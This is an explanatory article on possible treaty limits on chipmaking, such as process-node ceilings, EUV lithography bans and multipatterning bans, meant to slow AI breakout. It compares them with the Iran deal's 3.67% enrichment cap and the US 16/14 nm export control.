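# Process-node ceilings and bans on EUV lithography as treaty limits on chipmaking

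## How chips are printed and what a treaty could cap

Process-node ceilings and bans on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography are possible treaty limits on how advanced a state's chip factories (fabs) may be. Training and running the most capable AI systems takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few fabs can make. Proposals for international AI agreements therefore rely heavily on hardware controls, such as tracking chips, inspecting the buildings that house them, or capping how many a party may produce. A limit on the quality of chipmaking would add to those rules by holding a state's fabs to older manufacturing generations, so that a state leaving the treaty would start further from having a supply of AI chips.

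No treaty in force sets a process-node ceiling or bans EUV lithography. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight proposed agreements into categories. These include caps on chip production, export controls on fab equipment and inspections of fabs, but not a ceiling on the process generation a fab may use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) comes somewhat closer, listing restrictions on access to EUV machines and verifiable fab shutdowns among its interventions.

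The case for limiting chip quality rests on what happens when a state leaves the treaty. Treaties usually let members withdraw, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for an agreement that caps AI training, because the fastest frontier data centre so far was built in about that time. A state that already owns the chips could therefore build a data centre in roughly the length of the notice period.

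In a breakout, a state leaves or breaks a treaty and rushes to acquire the capability the treaty forbids. Breakout time is how long this takes, and so how long other states have to respond.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to AI. Their draft agreement lets existing chips keep running under monitoring, and they concede that breakout might be too quick as a result. By their rough estimate, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if states decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain behind them. A node ceiling would remove less, so rebuilding would take less time. It would also do nothing about chips that a state had already bought or stockpiled.

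For a treaty, factories matter more than chips because they last longer. The commentary in If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of a model treaty that accompanies a book on superintelligence, notes that AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a chip industry can keep producing them. It warns that a country could join the treaty, build up a supply chain as a member in good standing, and then withdraw, so it proposes stricter rules for chipmaking equipment than for chips. A cap on quantity alone would not fully address this risk. A state allowed to run a leading-edge production line at low volume keeps the machines, recipes and trained staff, and after withdrawing it would only need to add more machines and staff to expand production. The most restrictive proposal, an April 2026 essay titled *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, would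 close the advanced fabs altogether and give up about a decade of progress in AI hardware.

### Output, machines or process

A treaty could put the limit on what leaves a fab, on the machines inside it, or on the way the fab uses them.

A node ceiling limits output. A fab may own any equipment, but its chips may not be more advanced than a stated generation or measured dimension. An EUV ban limits machines. EUV machines are unusually easy to count because the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker and each one is expensive and complex. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, American Enterprise Institute, 2026) puts the price of each at $150 million to $400 million and the number of parts at more than 100,000. A multipatterning ban limits process. It would forbid fabs from building one fine layer out of several coarser patterns, which is how a fab without EUV prints features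 finer than its machines' resolution.

The process limit looks the hardest of the three to police. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes* notes that the same older scanners can make both ordinary 28 nm chips and chips close to the cutting edge. An inspector who finds one in a factory therefore learns little about which chips it prints.

### From wafer to die

A fab starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes what happens to it next. One machine deposits a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material. Another spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, over the film. In the next step, called exposure, the lithography machine (or scanner) uses light to transfer a pattern onto the resist from a mask (or reticle), a plate that holds the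 design of one layer.

The optics shrink the mask pattern fourfold. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* describes immersion scanners that expose a field of at most 26 by 33 mm at a time, repeating the exposure across the wafer. A conventional die must fit within one field, which limits its area to 858 mm².

Light makes the most common kind of resist soluble, and a developer washes away the exposed areas. Reactive gas or a chemical bath then etches away the uncovered film, leaving the pattern in the film that remains. For some layers, another machine fires ions into the silicon to adjust how it conducts. The fab strips the remaining resist and begins the next layer. When the last layer is done, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into dies, and each die goes into a package that connects it to the rest of a computer.

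A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and each must align with the ones below it to within nanometres. The accuracy of that alignment is called overlay. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and ASML says it can take up to four months to get from a design to volume output, so even a state with a finished fab could use up most of Finke's notice period before it had chips in quantity. Building a new fab is a much larger undertaking, which *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates at $10 billion to $20 billion, with equipment making up 70–80% of the cost.

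EUV machines print only the layers with the smallest features. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use longer wavelengths, print the rest, even in the newest fabs. An EUV ban therefore affects a few critical layers and leaves most of a fab's equipment in place.

### What one exposure can print

One formula sets the finest pattern that a scanner can print in a single exposure. ASML gives it for the smallest feature, or critical dimension. For a regular row of lines that feature is the half-pitch:

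half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Pitch is the distance between the centres of adjacent lines, and half-pitch is half of that. Numerical aperture (NA) measures how much light the optics can collect. Fine lines on a mask scatter light at wide angles, and a lens that misses this light cannot reproduce the lines on the wafer. The factor k1 accounts for everything else, namely the shape of the illumination, the resist, and software corrections to the mask. Engineers have worked for decades to lower k1, but it cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure.

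The most advanced machines short of EUV are immersion DUV scanners. They use light of 193 nm. In air their aperture could not exceed 1, so the scanner holds a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises it to 1.35, as ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains. With k1 at about 0.28:

0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm, a pitch of about 80 nm

ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* lists the same 40 nm half-pitch, and 38 nm under a special illumination, which corresponds to a k1 of about 0.27. At the physical limit of 0.25, the half-pitch would be 35.7 nm and the pitch about 71 nm. Better resists and masks cannot take a single immersion exposure past that limit, so a treaty could use it as a fixed reference point. *The History of Lithography, Part 2* (McLellan, 2020), written for the chip-design software company Cadence, notes that even an 80 nm pitch requires every line in the layer to run in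 the same direction.

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Almost every material absorbs it, air and glass included, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. The standard aperture is only 0.33, a quarter of the immersion figure, but the wavelength is fourteen times shorter:

0.32 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 ≈ 13 nm, a pitch of about 26 nm

This matches the 13 nm resolution in ASML's *EUV lithography systems*. Newer EUV machines, known as High-NA, raise the aperture to 0.55 and resolve 8 nm, for a pitch near 16 nm. ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE* reports that this makes features 1.7 times smaller and transistors 2.9 times denser (2.9 is about 1.7 squared).

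### From 80 nm to 40 and then 20

The smallest pitch a single exposure can print is 80 nanometres, but a fab can reach finer pitches by using several exposures for one layer. It prints a sparse pattern, fixes it in place, and then fills in the missing lines. Electronic Design's *A Look Behind the Mask of Multi-Patterning* explains that splitting a layout over several masks brings the pitch on each mask back within the scanner's range.

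The simplest form of multiple patterning is litho-etch-litho-etch, or LELE. Suppose a designer wants wires at a 40 nm pitch. Software assigns every other wire to mask A and the rest to mask B, so each mask carries lines at an 80 nm pitch. The fab exposes mask A and etches its lines into the wafer. It then applies fresh resist, exposes mask B shifted by 40 nm, and etches again, so the two sets of lines interleave.

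Only the scanner's aim keeps the two sets of lines aligned. If mask B lands 3 nm to the left, each of its lines is 3 nm too close to one neighbour and 3 nm too far from the other. McLellan puts the allowance for this error at 10 nm, so LELE achieves a pitch of about 50 nm rather than the 40 nm that simple halving would give.

ASML's best immersion scanners have since become more accurate, with overlay error falling from 3 nm in 2010 to 1 nm in 2021 (Raaijmakers, 2021). The error also depends on whether the same machine prints both patterns. For the NXT:1980Di, ASML specifies an error of at most 1.6 nm with one machine and at most 2.5 nm with two.

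Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) removes the need to align a second exposure. The fab prints temporary lines, called mandrels, at a pitch of 80 nm and trims them to a width of 20 nm. A deposition machine then coats everything, including the sides of the mandrels, with a film 20 nm thick. A plasma etches straight down, which clears the film from the flat surfaces but leaves upright walls, called spacers, on the sides of the mandrels. When the fab removes the mandrels, two spacers remain for each one, and the pitch is 40 nm.

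Since the thickness of a film now sets the distance between lines, LELE's 10 nm allowance is no longer needed. But the process produces only a plain grating of continuous lines. A circuit needs wires that start and stop, so the fab needs at least one more mask, a cut mask, to divide the lines into pieces, and that mask does have to line up with the existing pattern.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) applies the spacer technique twice. For example, a chipmaker can coat mandrels 30 nm wide, set at a pitch of 80 nm, with a 10 nm film. Etching the film and removing the mandrels leaves 10 nm spacers at a pitch of 40 nm. These spacers become the mandrels for a second 10 nm film, and repeating the steps leaves 10 nm lines at a pitch of 20 nm. Starting from ASML's 38 nm half-pitch, which is a pitch of 76 nm, SAQP produces a pitch of 19 nm. *Two-Dimensional Metal Routing with SAQP-Class Patterning*,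 by the lithography writer chentfred, gives that figure as the method's limit.

One mask defines the mandrels, and the rest are for cuts and blocks. For a metal layer with bends, chentfred counts three masks in all, or four at worst. For a different cell layout, *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach* (chentfred) gives one mask for the mandrels and up to four more to finish the wires.

*Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes a laboratory run of the process on fins, the upright ridges of silicon that form modern transistors. The team began with an immersion pattern at a pitch of 90 nm, which the process divides by four to 22.5 nm. They transferred the pattern to mandrels, deposited silicon dioxide spacers, etched the spacers with a fluorine plasma and burned out the mandrels with an oxygen plasma. After an acid clean they deposited and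 etched a second set of spacers, removed the first set with a chlorine plasma, and cut the pattern into the silicon. The fins were 7 nm wide at the top, and the width varied by 0.6 nm (three standard deviations). Edge roughness was about 2.2 nm, more than the team wanted. Semiconductor Digest reports that imec, a Belgian research centre, specifies 0.5 nm of width variation and less than 1 nm of roughness for pitches between 18 and 24 nm.

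Spacers also introduce their own error, called pitch walk. If a 20 nm mandrel comes out at 22 nm, the gap it leaves behind is 2 nm too wide and the gap beside it is 2 nm too narrow, so the lines sit in pairs instead of being evenly spaced. In SAQP, errors from the first round of spacers carry into the second.

All of this takes time on expensive machines. Fedasiuk and Torres count more than 80 lithography steps in a modern 7 nm logic chip. Without EUV, the dozen or so most critical layers need two, three or four exposures each. They estimate that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many immersion-scanner hours per wafer as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does with EUV. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) adds that repeated exposure sharply lowers yield, the share of dies that work. Both organisations argue for tighter export controls, but the engineering literature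 supports the same conclusion about cost. McLellan, who has no policy case to make, expects the extra masks and steps to become prohibitively expensive while they are still technically feasible.

The pitches show how differently the limits would bite:

| Method | Finest pitch | Masks for one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, one exposure | about 80 nm | 1 |
| Immersion DUV with LELE | 40 nm in principle, about 50 nm in McLellan's account | 2, plus any cuts |
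| Immersion DUV with SADP | about 40 nm | 1, plus cuts |
| Immersion DUV with SAQP | about 20 nm | 1, plus two to four for cuts and blocks |
| EUV (NA 0.33), one exposure | about 26 nm | 1 |

Keeping a fab's wires near 80 nm requires banning both EUV and multipatterning. A fab without EUV can still use SAQP to draw straight lines finer than a standard EUV machine prints in one pass, though it loses speed, yield and freedom of layout. A ban on multipatterning alone would still let the fab print at 26 nm with EUV.

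A general ban on multipatterning would also affect much more than AI processors, since memory makers were the first to use SAQP in mass production. The treaty would have to define multipatterning, too. McLellan recalls that at the 20/22 nm generation, chipmakers exposed some layers twice in a single coat of resist, once for the horizontal lines and once for the vertical. He does not count this as true double patterning, even though it used two masks for one layer. A treaty that forbade "more than one exposure per layer" would cover that practice, but one that forbade only repeated etching would not.

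### Node names and measured dimensions

Process-node names are a poor basis for a treaty ceiling. A process node, such as "28 nm" or "7 nm", is a generation of manufacturing, and the number in its name no longer matches the size of any feature on the chip. Gao, Yockey and Chertouh (2025), in *Using Targeted Industrial Policy to Address National Security Implications of Chinese Chips*, say the name is commercial and has no correlation with gate length or half-pitch. They cite Intel's 22 nm process, whose gates are 90 nm apart. Similarly, the machines ASML sells for the leading-edge "2 nm" generation have a resolution of 8 nm.

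Process names also can't be used to rank processes from different companies. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut open a phone chip from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC and found that its 7 nm-class process has a tighter minimum metal pitch than Intel ships on 18A, a far newer generation. A ceiling defined only as "nothing below 7 nm" would let each fab decide whether its process was covered, because fabs choose the names.

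Measured dimensions are harder to dispute, because anyone with the chip and a good electron microscope can check them. Metal pitch is the centre-to-centre distance between neighbouring wires in a wiring layer. Gate pitch is the same distance between neighbouring transistor gates, the electrodes that switch transistors on and off. Cell height is the height of the rows in which designers place standard cells, the small ready-made circuits they assemble into a chip.

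Transistor density combines these into one number, in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). Ahmad and Wagner use a version known as the Bohr metric, a weighted average over two standard cells: 60% for a simple logic gate called a NAND2 and 40% for a scan flip-flop, a larger cell that stores one bit. TSMC's N6 process shows how it works. Its gate pitch is 57 nm and its cell height 240 nm. A NAND2 has four transistors and takes up three gate pitches in width, so

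4 / (3 × 57 nm × 240 nm) ≈ 97 MTr/mm²

The flip-flop packs its transistors more closely, and the weighted figure for N6 comes to 107.7.

Which processes exceed a cap depends on the measure it uses. SMIC's process looks more advanced than Intel's 18A by metal pitch alone, but 18A is well ahead by density. Intel can space its wires further apart because it moved the power supply to the back of the wafer, which frees space on the front. The density figure describes small cells packed edge to edge. On a real chip, the wiring between cells limits how much of that density a designer can use, and Ahmad and Wagner treat the figure as an upper bound.

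## The 3.67% enrichment cap on Iran

The idea of capping a product's quality as well as its quantity comes from nuclear diplomacy. In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for 15 years, among other limits, and the other parties agreed to lift sanctions.

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors need 3–5%, while weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. The 3.67% cap therefore let Iran make reactor fuel but kept its uranium well below weapons grade. A node ceiling would similarly let a state make chips for cars and appliances but not the most capable AI chips.

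### The limits Iran accepted

The cap was one of several limits in the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), and they ran for different lengths of time:

| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67%, or the equivalent | 15 years |
| Centrifuges | 5,060 working machines, all of the early IR-1 type | 10 years |
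| Sites | Enrichment at Natanz only, none at the Fordow plant | 15 years |
| Research | Uranium tests on four newer centrifuge types, in small numbers | 10 years |
| Centrifuge parts | Surveillance of rotor tubes and bellows | 20 years |

Iran had to sell or dilute any enriched uranium above 300 kg. It stored surplus centrifuges at sites monitored by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, and used them only to replace machines that failed.

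The research rules were unusually detailed. When Iran tested its IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges, it had to use welded pipes to mix the enriched and depleted gas back together, so that no enriched uranium was left over. Engineers could simulate new designs on computers, but for ten years they needed approval from a commission of the parties before testing a prototype. Iran also gave up every enrichment method other than centrifuges, including lasers, for ten years.

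The IAEA certified the first results before sanctions relief began in January 2016. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that by then Iran had eliminated 98% of its uranium stockpile and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of the total.

US officials estimated that Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months before the deal, and that it would take at least a year under the deal. These figures cover only the time to produce the uranium, and building a weapon would take longer.

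### Separative work

Operators enrich uranium in centrifuges, which are cylinders that spin at very high speed in a vacuum. They fill each centrifuge with uranium hexafluoride gas. The heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, move towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine separates very little, so operators connect many in a cascade, which turns the incoming gas, or feed, into an enriched product and a depleted waste called tails.

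Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. Bernstein (2009), in *SWU for U and Me*, traces the unit to an unpublished 1941 paper by the physicist Paul Dirac and gives the formula:

work = P × V(x of product) + W × V(x of waste) − F × V(x of feed)

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed in kilograms, and x is the share of uranium-235 in each. V is the value function.

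Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls derived the function in 1942. They argued that a separating device does useful work only where it acts on two unlike molecules, and that the share of unlike pairs is proportional to x(1 − x). In natural uranium almost every pair consists of two uranium-238 atoms, so most of the effort is wasted. At 3.67% the share of unlike pairs is five times as high. Bernstein finds this justification puzzling, since a centrifuge acts on single molecules, but the whole industry uses the function. Its main consequence is that the early part of enrichment takes most of the work.

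Suppose an operator wants 1 kg of uranium at 90% and leaves 0.3% in the tails. Natural uranium contains 0.711%. The uranium-235 going in must equal the uranium-235 coming out, which fixes the amount of feed:

F = (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 218.2 kg

All but 1 kg of this becomes waste. The value function is 1.758 at 90%, 5.771 at 0.3% and 4.869 at 0.711%, so

work = 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869 ≈ 193 units

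If the operator starts with uranium at 3.67%, where V is 3.028, the feed falls to 26.6 kg:

work = 1.758 + 25.6 × 5.771 − 26.6 × 3.028 ≈ 69 units

The other 124 units, or 64% of the total, went into reaching 3.67%. By that stage the operator has already discarded about 192 of the 217 kg of waste. The same calculation for higher starting levels gives:

| Starting material | Feed for 1 kg at 90% | Work still to do | Share of work done |
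|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 218 kg | 193 units | 0% |
| 3.67% | 26.6 kg | 69 units | 64% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 18.5 units | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 4.5 units | 98% |

*Another Dirac* (Bernstein, 2010) gives figures for enriching uranium to 95% with 0.25% tails that follow the same pattern: 232 units from natural uranium, 72 from 4.4% and 22.5 from 19.9%. The totals depend on how much uranium the operator is willing to waste. Raising the tails to 0.5% reduces the 232 units to 172 but requires more feed.

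### Why the cap needed a stockpile limit

Enriching natural uranium to 3.67% takes nearly two-thirds of the separative work needed to reach weapons grade. How much a stock of 3.67% uranium shortens a breakout depends on its size.

Bernstein estimates that an implosion bomb contains about 20 kg of uranium. Making that much at 90% enrichment would take about 530 kg of uranium at 3.67%, or close to 790 kg of uranium hexafluoride. The 300 kg of hexafluoride that Iran could keep contains only about 203 kg of uranium, enough for 7.6 kg at 90%. Iran would have had to start from natural uranium to make the rest.

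The time this adds depends on how fast the centrifuges work. Bernstein gives a theoretical limit of about five units a year for the machines Iran was using in 2010, and he thinks they produced at most half that. If each of the 5,060 permitted IR-1s produced one unit a year, Iran would need about seven months to make 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium with the full 300 kg in stock. It would need a little over three months with a large enough stock at 3.67%, and about a week with a large enough stock at 60%.

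The seven months would rise to between ten and eleven for a bomb that used the IAEA's planning figure, which is equivalent to about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. That is close to the official estimate of a year, though the calculation leaves out the time needed to reconnect the cascades.

Without a stockpile limit, Iran could have halved its breakout time while obeying the cap. At the same rate, the permitted centrifuges would have produced enough 3.67% uranium for a bomb, once enriched further, in about six months. If Iran had kept running all of the roughly 19,000 centrifuges it had before the deal, the final step from 3.67% to weapons grade would have taken less than four weeks. The cap added a useful amount of time only because Iran could keep so little uranium and run so few centrifuges.

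### After the US withdrawal

The United States withdrew in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year. From July 2019 it broke them in stages, beginning with the stockpile limit and the 3.67% cap, and later that year it resumed enrichment at Fordow. It began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% in April. In July 2024 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, estimated the breakout time at one or two weeks.

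Iran took almost two years to go from its first breach of the deal to 60% enrichment, much longer than the dash that breakout estimates assume, and it announced its main steps as it took them. Other governments had time to respond, but their negotiations did not restore the deal. A long breakout time gives other states time to act, but they may not agree on what to do.

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined the campaign. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes Iran's enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged, apart from one at Isfahan whose condition is unknown. In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. In August, France, Germany and the United Kingdom invoked "snapback", the deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions, and the sanctions returned in late September.

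A second and wider war began on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other cities. The fighting again hit nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026) reports that the two sides reached a ceasefire on 8 April, that Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on 18 June allowing 60 days to negotiate a final nuclear agreement, and that the deadline passed on 17 August without an agreement.

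In November 2026 inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the IAEA's last estimate of the stockpile included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That estimate dates from the day the 2025 bombing began, and the agency cannot establish the stockpile's current size or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Iran told the IAEA that it would not discuss resuming monitoring while the United States was threatening its nuclear facilities. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the agency's board on 19 November. Iran also refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad under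 any deal with the United States, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

The missing stockpile matters because uranium enriched to 60% needs little further enrichment to reach 90%. By the formula above, 440.9 kg would yield about 293 kg at 90%. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

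The material for a single 20 kg bomb would take only about 91 more units. A small hall of 500 IR-1s, at one unit a year each, could do that in under ten weeks. This helps explain the agency's concern about the Isfahan plant. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing started. According to the Reuters report, the IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

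### Uranium, wafers and centrifuges

Uranium enriched to 3.67% can go back into a centrifuge for further enrichment, so the work already done on it is not lost. A fab cannot turn a finished 28 nm wafer into 7 nm chips, because no later step can shrink the transistors and wires already etched into it. The fab has to start with a blank wafer. In this respect a node ceiling would hold better than the enrichment cap did, because stockpiling permitted wafers would not bring a state any closer to its first 7 nm chip.

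But older chips are still useful for AI, whereas no quantity of uranium enriched to 3.67% will make a practical weapon. A developer that lacks the best chips can use a larger number of worse ones, though this takes more money and electricity. A node ceiling therefore makes computing power more expensive but doesn't cap the total. A treaty meant to limit the total would still need to limit the number of AI chips.

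The parties also let Iran use imported fuel enriched above the cap. The Associated Press reports that the reactor at Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, and the parties did not count the Russian fuel assemblies towards the 300 kg stockpile limit. A state under a node ceiling could likewise run AI chips from foreign fabs unless the treaty restricted those too.

A state that withdrew from a chip treaty would keep its machines, trained staff and know-how. This makes fab equipment more like centrifuges than uranium. The same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or weapons-grade uranium, depending on how many times the operator sends the gas through them. Similarly, a state could use its existing immersion scanners for multipatterning after leaving the treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists such dual-use equipment among the challenges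 that nuclear and AI agreements share.

The closest parallel to an EUV ban is the rule that held Iran to IR-1 centrifuges. Bernstein estimated in 2010 that the best modern machines could do more than 100 units of work a year, and Iran's at most about 2.5. At those rates, fewer than 130 of the best machines could match all 5,060 IR-1s. If the parties had capped only the enrichment level, Iran could have installed much better centrifuges and used them to make uranium enriched to 3.67%. That would have sharply cut its breakout time without breaching the deal. A treaty that set a node ceiling but let fabs keep EUV machines for permitted chips would have the same weakness.

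Even under the limits on centrifuges, Iran could build up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 machines a year from the end of the eighth year. It had to leave out the rotors until after year ten and store the machines under IAEA monitoring. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, warned that this would give Iran a "surge capacity" as soon as the first set of limits ended. A chip treaty that let a state buy or build advanced tools during the treaty's term would face the same problem, even if the tools stayed in storage.

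The Iran deal also covered the equipment used to make centrifuges. Iran had to declare the machines that shaped its rotor tubes, and the IAEA could monitor them continuously. Chipmaking equipment might be easier to control. Baker points out that the supply chain for high-end chips is highly concentrated, while uranium sources and nuclear facilities are relatively spread out. Iran manufactured its own centrifuges, but a state that wants EUV machines has only one commercial supplier.

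Know-how is harder to limit than equipment, which can be put in storage. The parties could not undo what Iranian engineers had already learned, so they restricted what the engineers could test next. An equivalent rule for chips would cover research lines and trial production as well as commercial fabs. Otherwise, a fab could practise quadruple patterning on test wafers during the treaty and have a working recipe ready if the state withdrew.

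### One number or several

Enrichment is also easier to measure than a process node because it is a single physical quantity, the share of uranium-235, and every laboratory should get the same answer from the same sample. The deal let the IAEA install instruments that measure enrichment while a plant is running. Centrifuge plants scatter tiny particles of uranium, which inspectors can collect and analyse. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI.

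No single measurement defines a process node. Metal pitch, gate pitch and transistor density each describe only part of it, so a treaty would have to specify which of them counted. The value function shows that enriching uranium to 3.67% takes 64% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, but no accepted formula gives the share of the work towards 7 nm that a 28 nm fab has done. Negotiators choosing a node ceiling would have to rely on engineering judgement and the history of particular fabs to estimate how long it would delay a country.

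The Iran deal's rules on centrifuges may offer a better model, since centrifuges, like process nodes, are hard to describe with one number. The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* called for an agreed template for describing each of eight centrifuge types and an agreed procedure for measuring the performance of three of them. Both had to be ready by the day the limits took effect. For a node ceiling, the template could list the pitches and cell sizes of each permitted process, and the procedure could specify which chips inspectors would cut open and how they would measure them.

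## The US 16/14-nanometre rule and where to draw a node ceiling

The closest thing in law to a node ceiling is a US export control that took effect on 7 October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports, applies to chip factories in China. A supplier needs a licence to send such a factory any chipmaking item under US jurisdiction, from a scanner to a spare part, if it knows that the factory's chips pass any of three technical thresholds. The thresholds cover logic chips (which include all processors) and the two main types of memory, NAND flash (which stores files) and DRAM (which holds the data a processor is working on).

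A supplier needs a licence to knowingly equip a Chinese fab that makes 7 nm chips, but the fab does not violate the rule by making them. The bureau normally refuses these licences, and decides case by case only for fabs in China that belong to companies from the United States and certain partner countries. A supplier counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability that the fab makes such chips, and officials can infer knowledge when a supplier avoids finding out. A supplier of chipmaking equipment also needs a licence if it cannot tell what a fab makes.

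Chinese output has passed the rule's thresholds because the rule restricts help to Chinese chipmakers, not their production. Gao and colleagues report that Yangtze Memory Technologies makes NAND with 232 layers, above the US threshold of 128. A treaty ceiling would bind the state itself, but it would need similar definitions, and the US experience shows where those tend to fail.

### The thresholds and their revisions

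| Chip type | October 2022 | December 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Non-planar transistors, or a node of 16/14 nm or less | Same | Same |
| NAND flash | 128 layers or more | Same | Same |
| DRAM | Half-pitch of 18 nm or less | Cell area below 0.0019 µm², or density above 0.288 gigabits per mm² | Cell area below 0.0026 µm², density above 0.20 gigabits per mm², or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

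The US rule counts a logic chip as advanced if it is made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or if it uses non-planar transistors. In a non-planar transistor, current runs through an upright fin or a stack of thin sheets instead of a flat layer at the surface of the silicon, which gives the gate better control over the current. For the node test, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* refers to a figure in the 2016 edition of an industry forecast, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems. A fab therefore cannot escape the rule just by calling its process "18 nm", though someone still has to judge which generation on the roadmap the process matches.

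The DRAM test has given the most trouble. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) report in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, an article for the chip-industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, that the Chinese memory maker CXMT's process fell under the 2022 controls. In 2023 the US changed how it calculated half-pitch, which put the same process a nanometre or two on the permitted side. CXMT also renamed the process from 17 nm or 18.5 nm to 19 nm.

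The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) replaced the half-pitch test with limits on cell area and memory density. Under the old test, a fab could fit much more memory into the same area without shrinking the half-pitch, by using more compact cells or stacking DRAM vertically. The test also did not capture high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most AI accelerators. Under the new rule, a stack's density is its total capacity divided by the area it takes up, so adding layers raises the density.

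The bureau said it did not intend the new figures to change which fabs the controls affected at the time. The arithmetic supports this. In the usual DRAM layout, a cell takes up six times the square of the half-pitch:

6 × (18 nm)² = 1,944 nm² ≈ 0.0019 µm²

The cell-area limit in force in August 2026, 0.0026 µm², corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nm. A process with a true half-pitch of 19 nm would have cells of about 0.0022 µm², so this limit would cover it, but the December 2024 limit would not have. The 3,000-via test covers HBM more directly, since through-silicon vias are the vertical wires that connect the dies in a stack.

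The DRAM test changed at least three times in under four years. A US agency can change its test by publishing a new rule, but changing fixed numbers in a treaty would require all the parties to agree to an amendment. Negotiators could instead let a technical commission update the measurements, as the Iran deal gave a commission of the parties a say over new centrifuge designs. They would also have to specify the method of measurement in the treaty, because a change in method alone was enough to put CXMT on the other side of the limit.

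### Buildings and the wafer bridge

Two definitions determine which factories the thresholds affect. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "production" as every stage from product engineering and manufacture to assembly, testing and quality assurance. A "facility" is a building or outdoor area in which people use an item for a particular purpose.

Three weeks after the rule took effect, the bureau answered companies' questions about it, and a law firm summarised the published answers in the National Law Review. The bureau defined a fabrication facility as the building where production at the restricted level takes place, so the controls do not cover plants that only assemble, test or package the chips. If one building on a campus works at 14 nm and another at 28 nm, the restriction applies only to the first, but if both lines share a building, it applies to the whole building.

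This approach spared China's large output of older chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) describes the original controls as "interfering with commercial trade no more than necessary". But the approach also gave chipmakers a reason to put restricted and unrestricted work in neighbouring buildings.

SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, has two fabs joined by a bridge. Patel and colleagues report that an automated overhead track can carry wafers across the bridge, so the two buildings work as one cleanroom. But they were legally separate, and only the one that made advanced logic for AI chips was on the US Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive US goods. The other officially ran only older processes, and could import equipment that the first could not.

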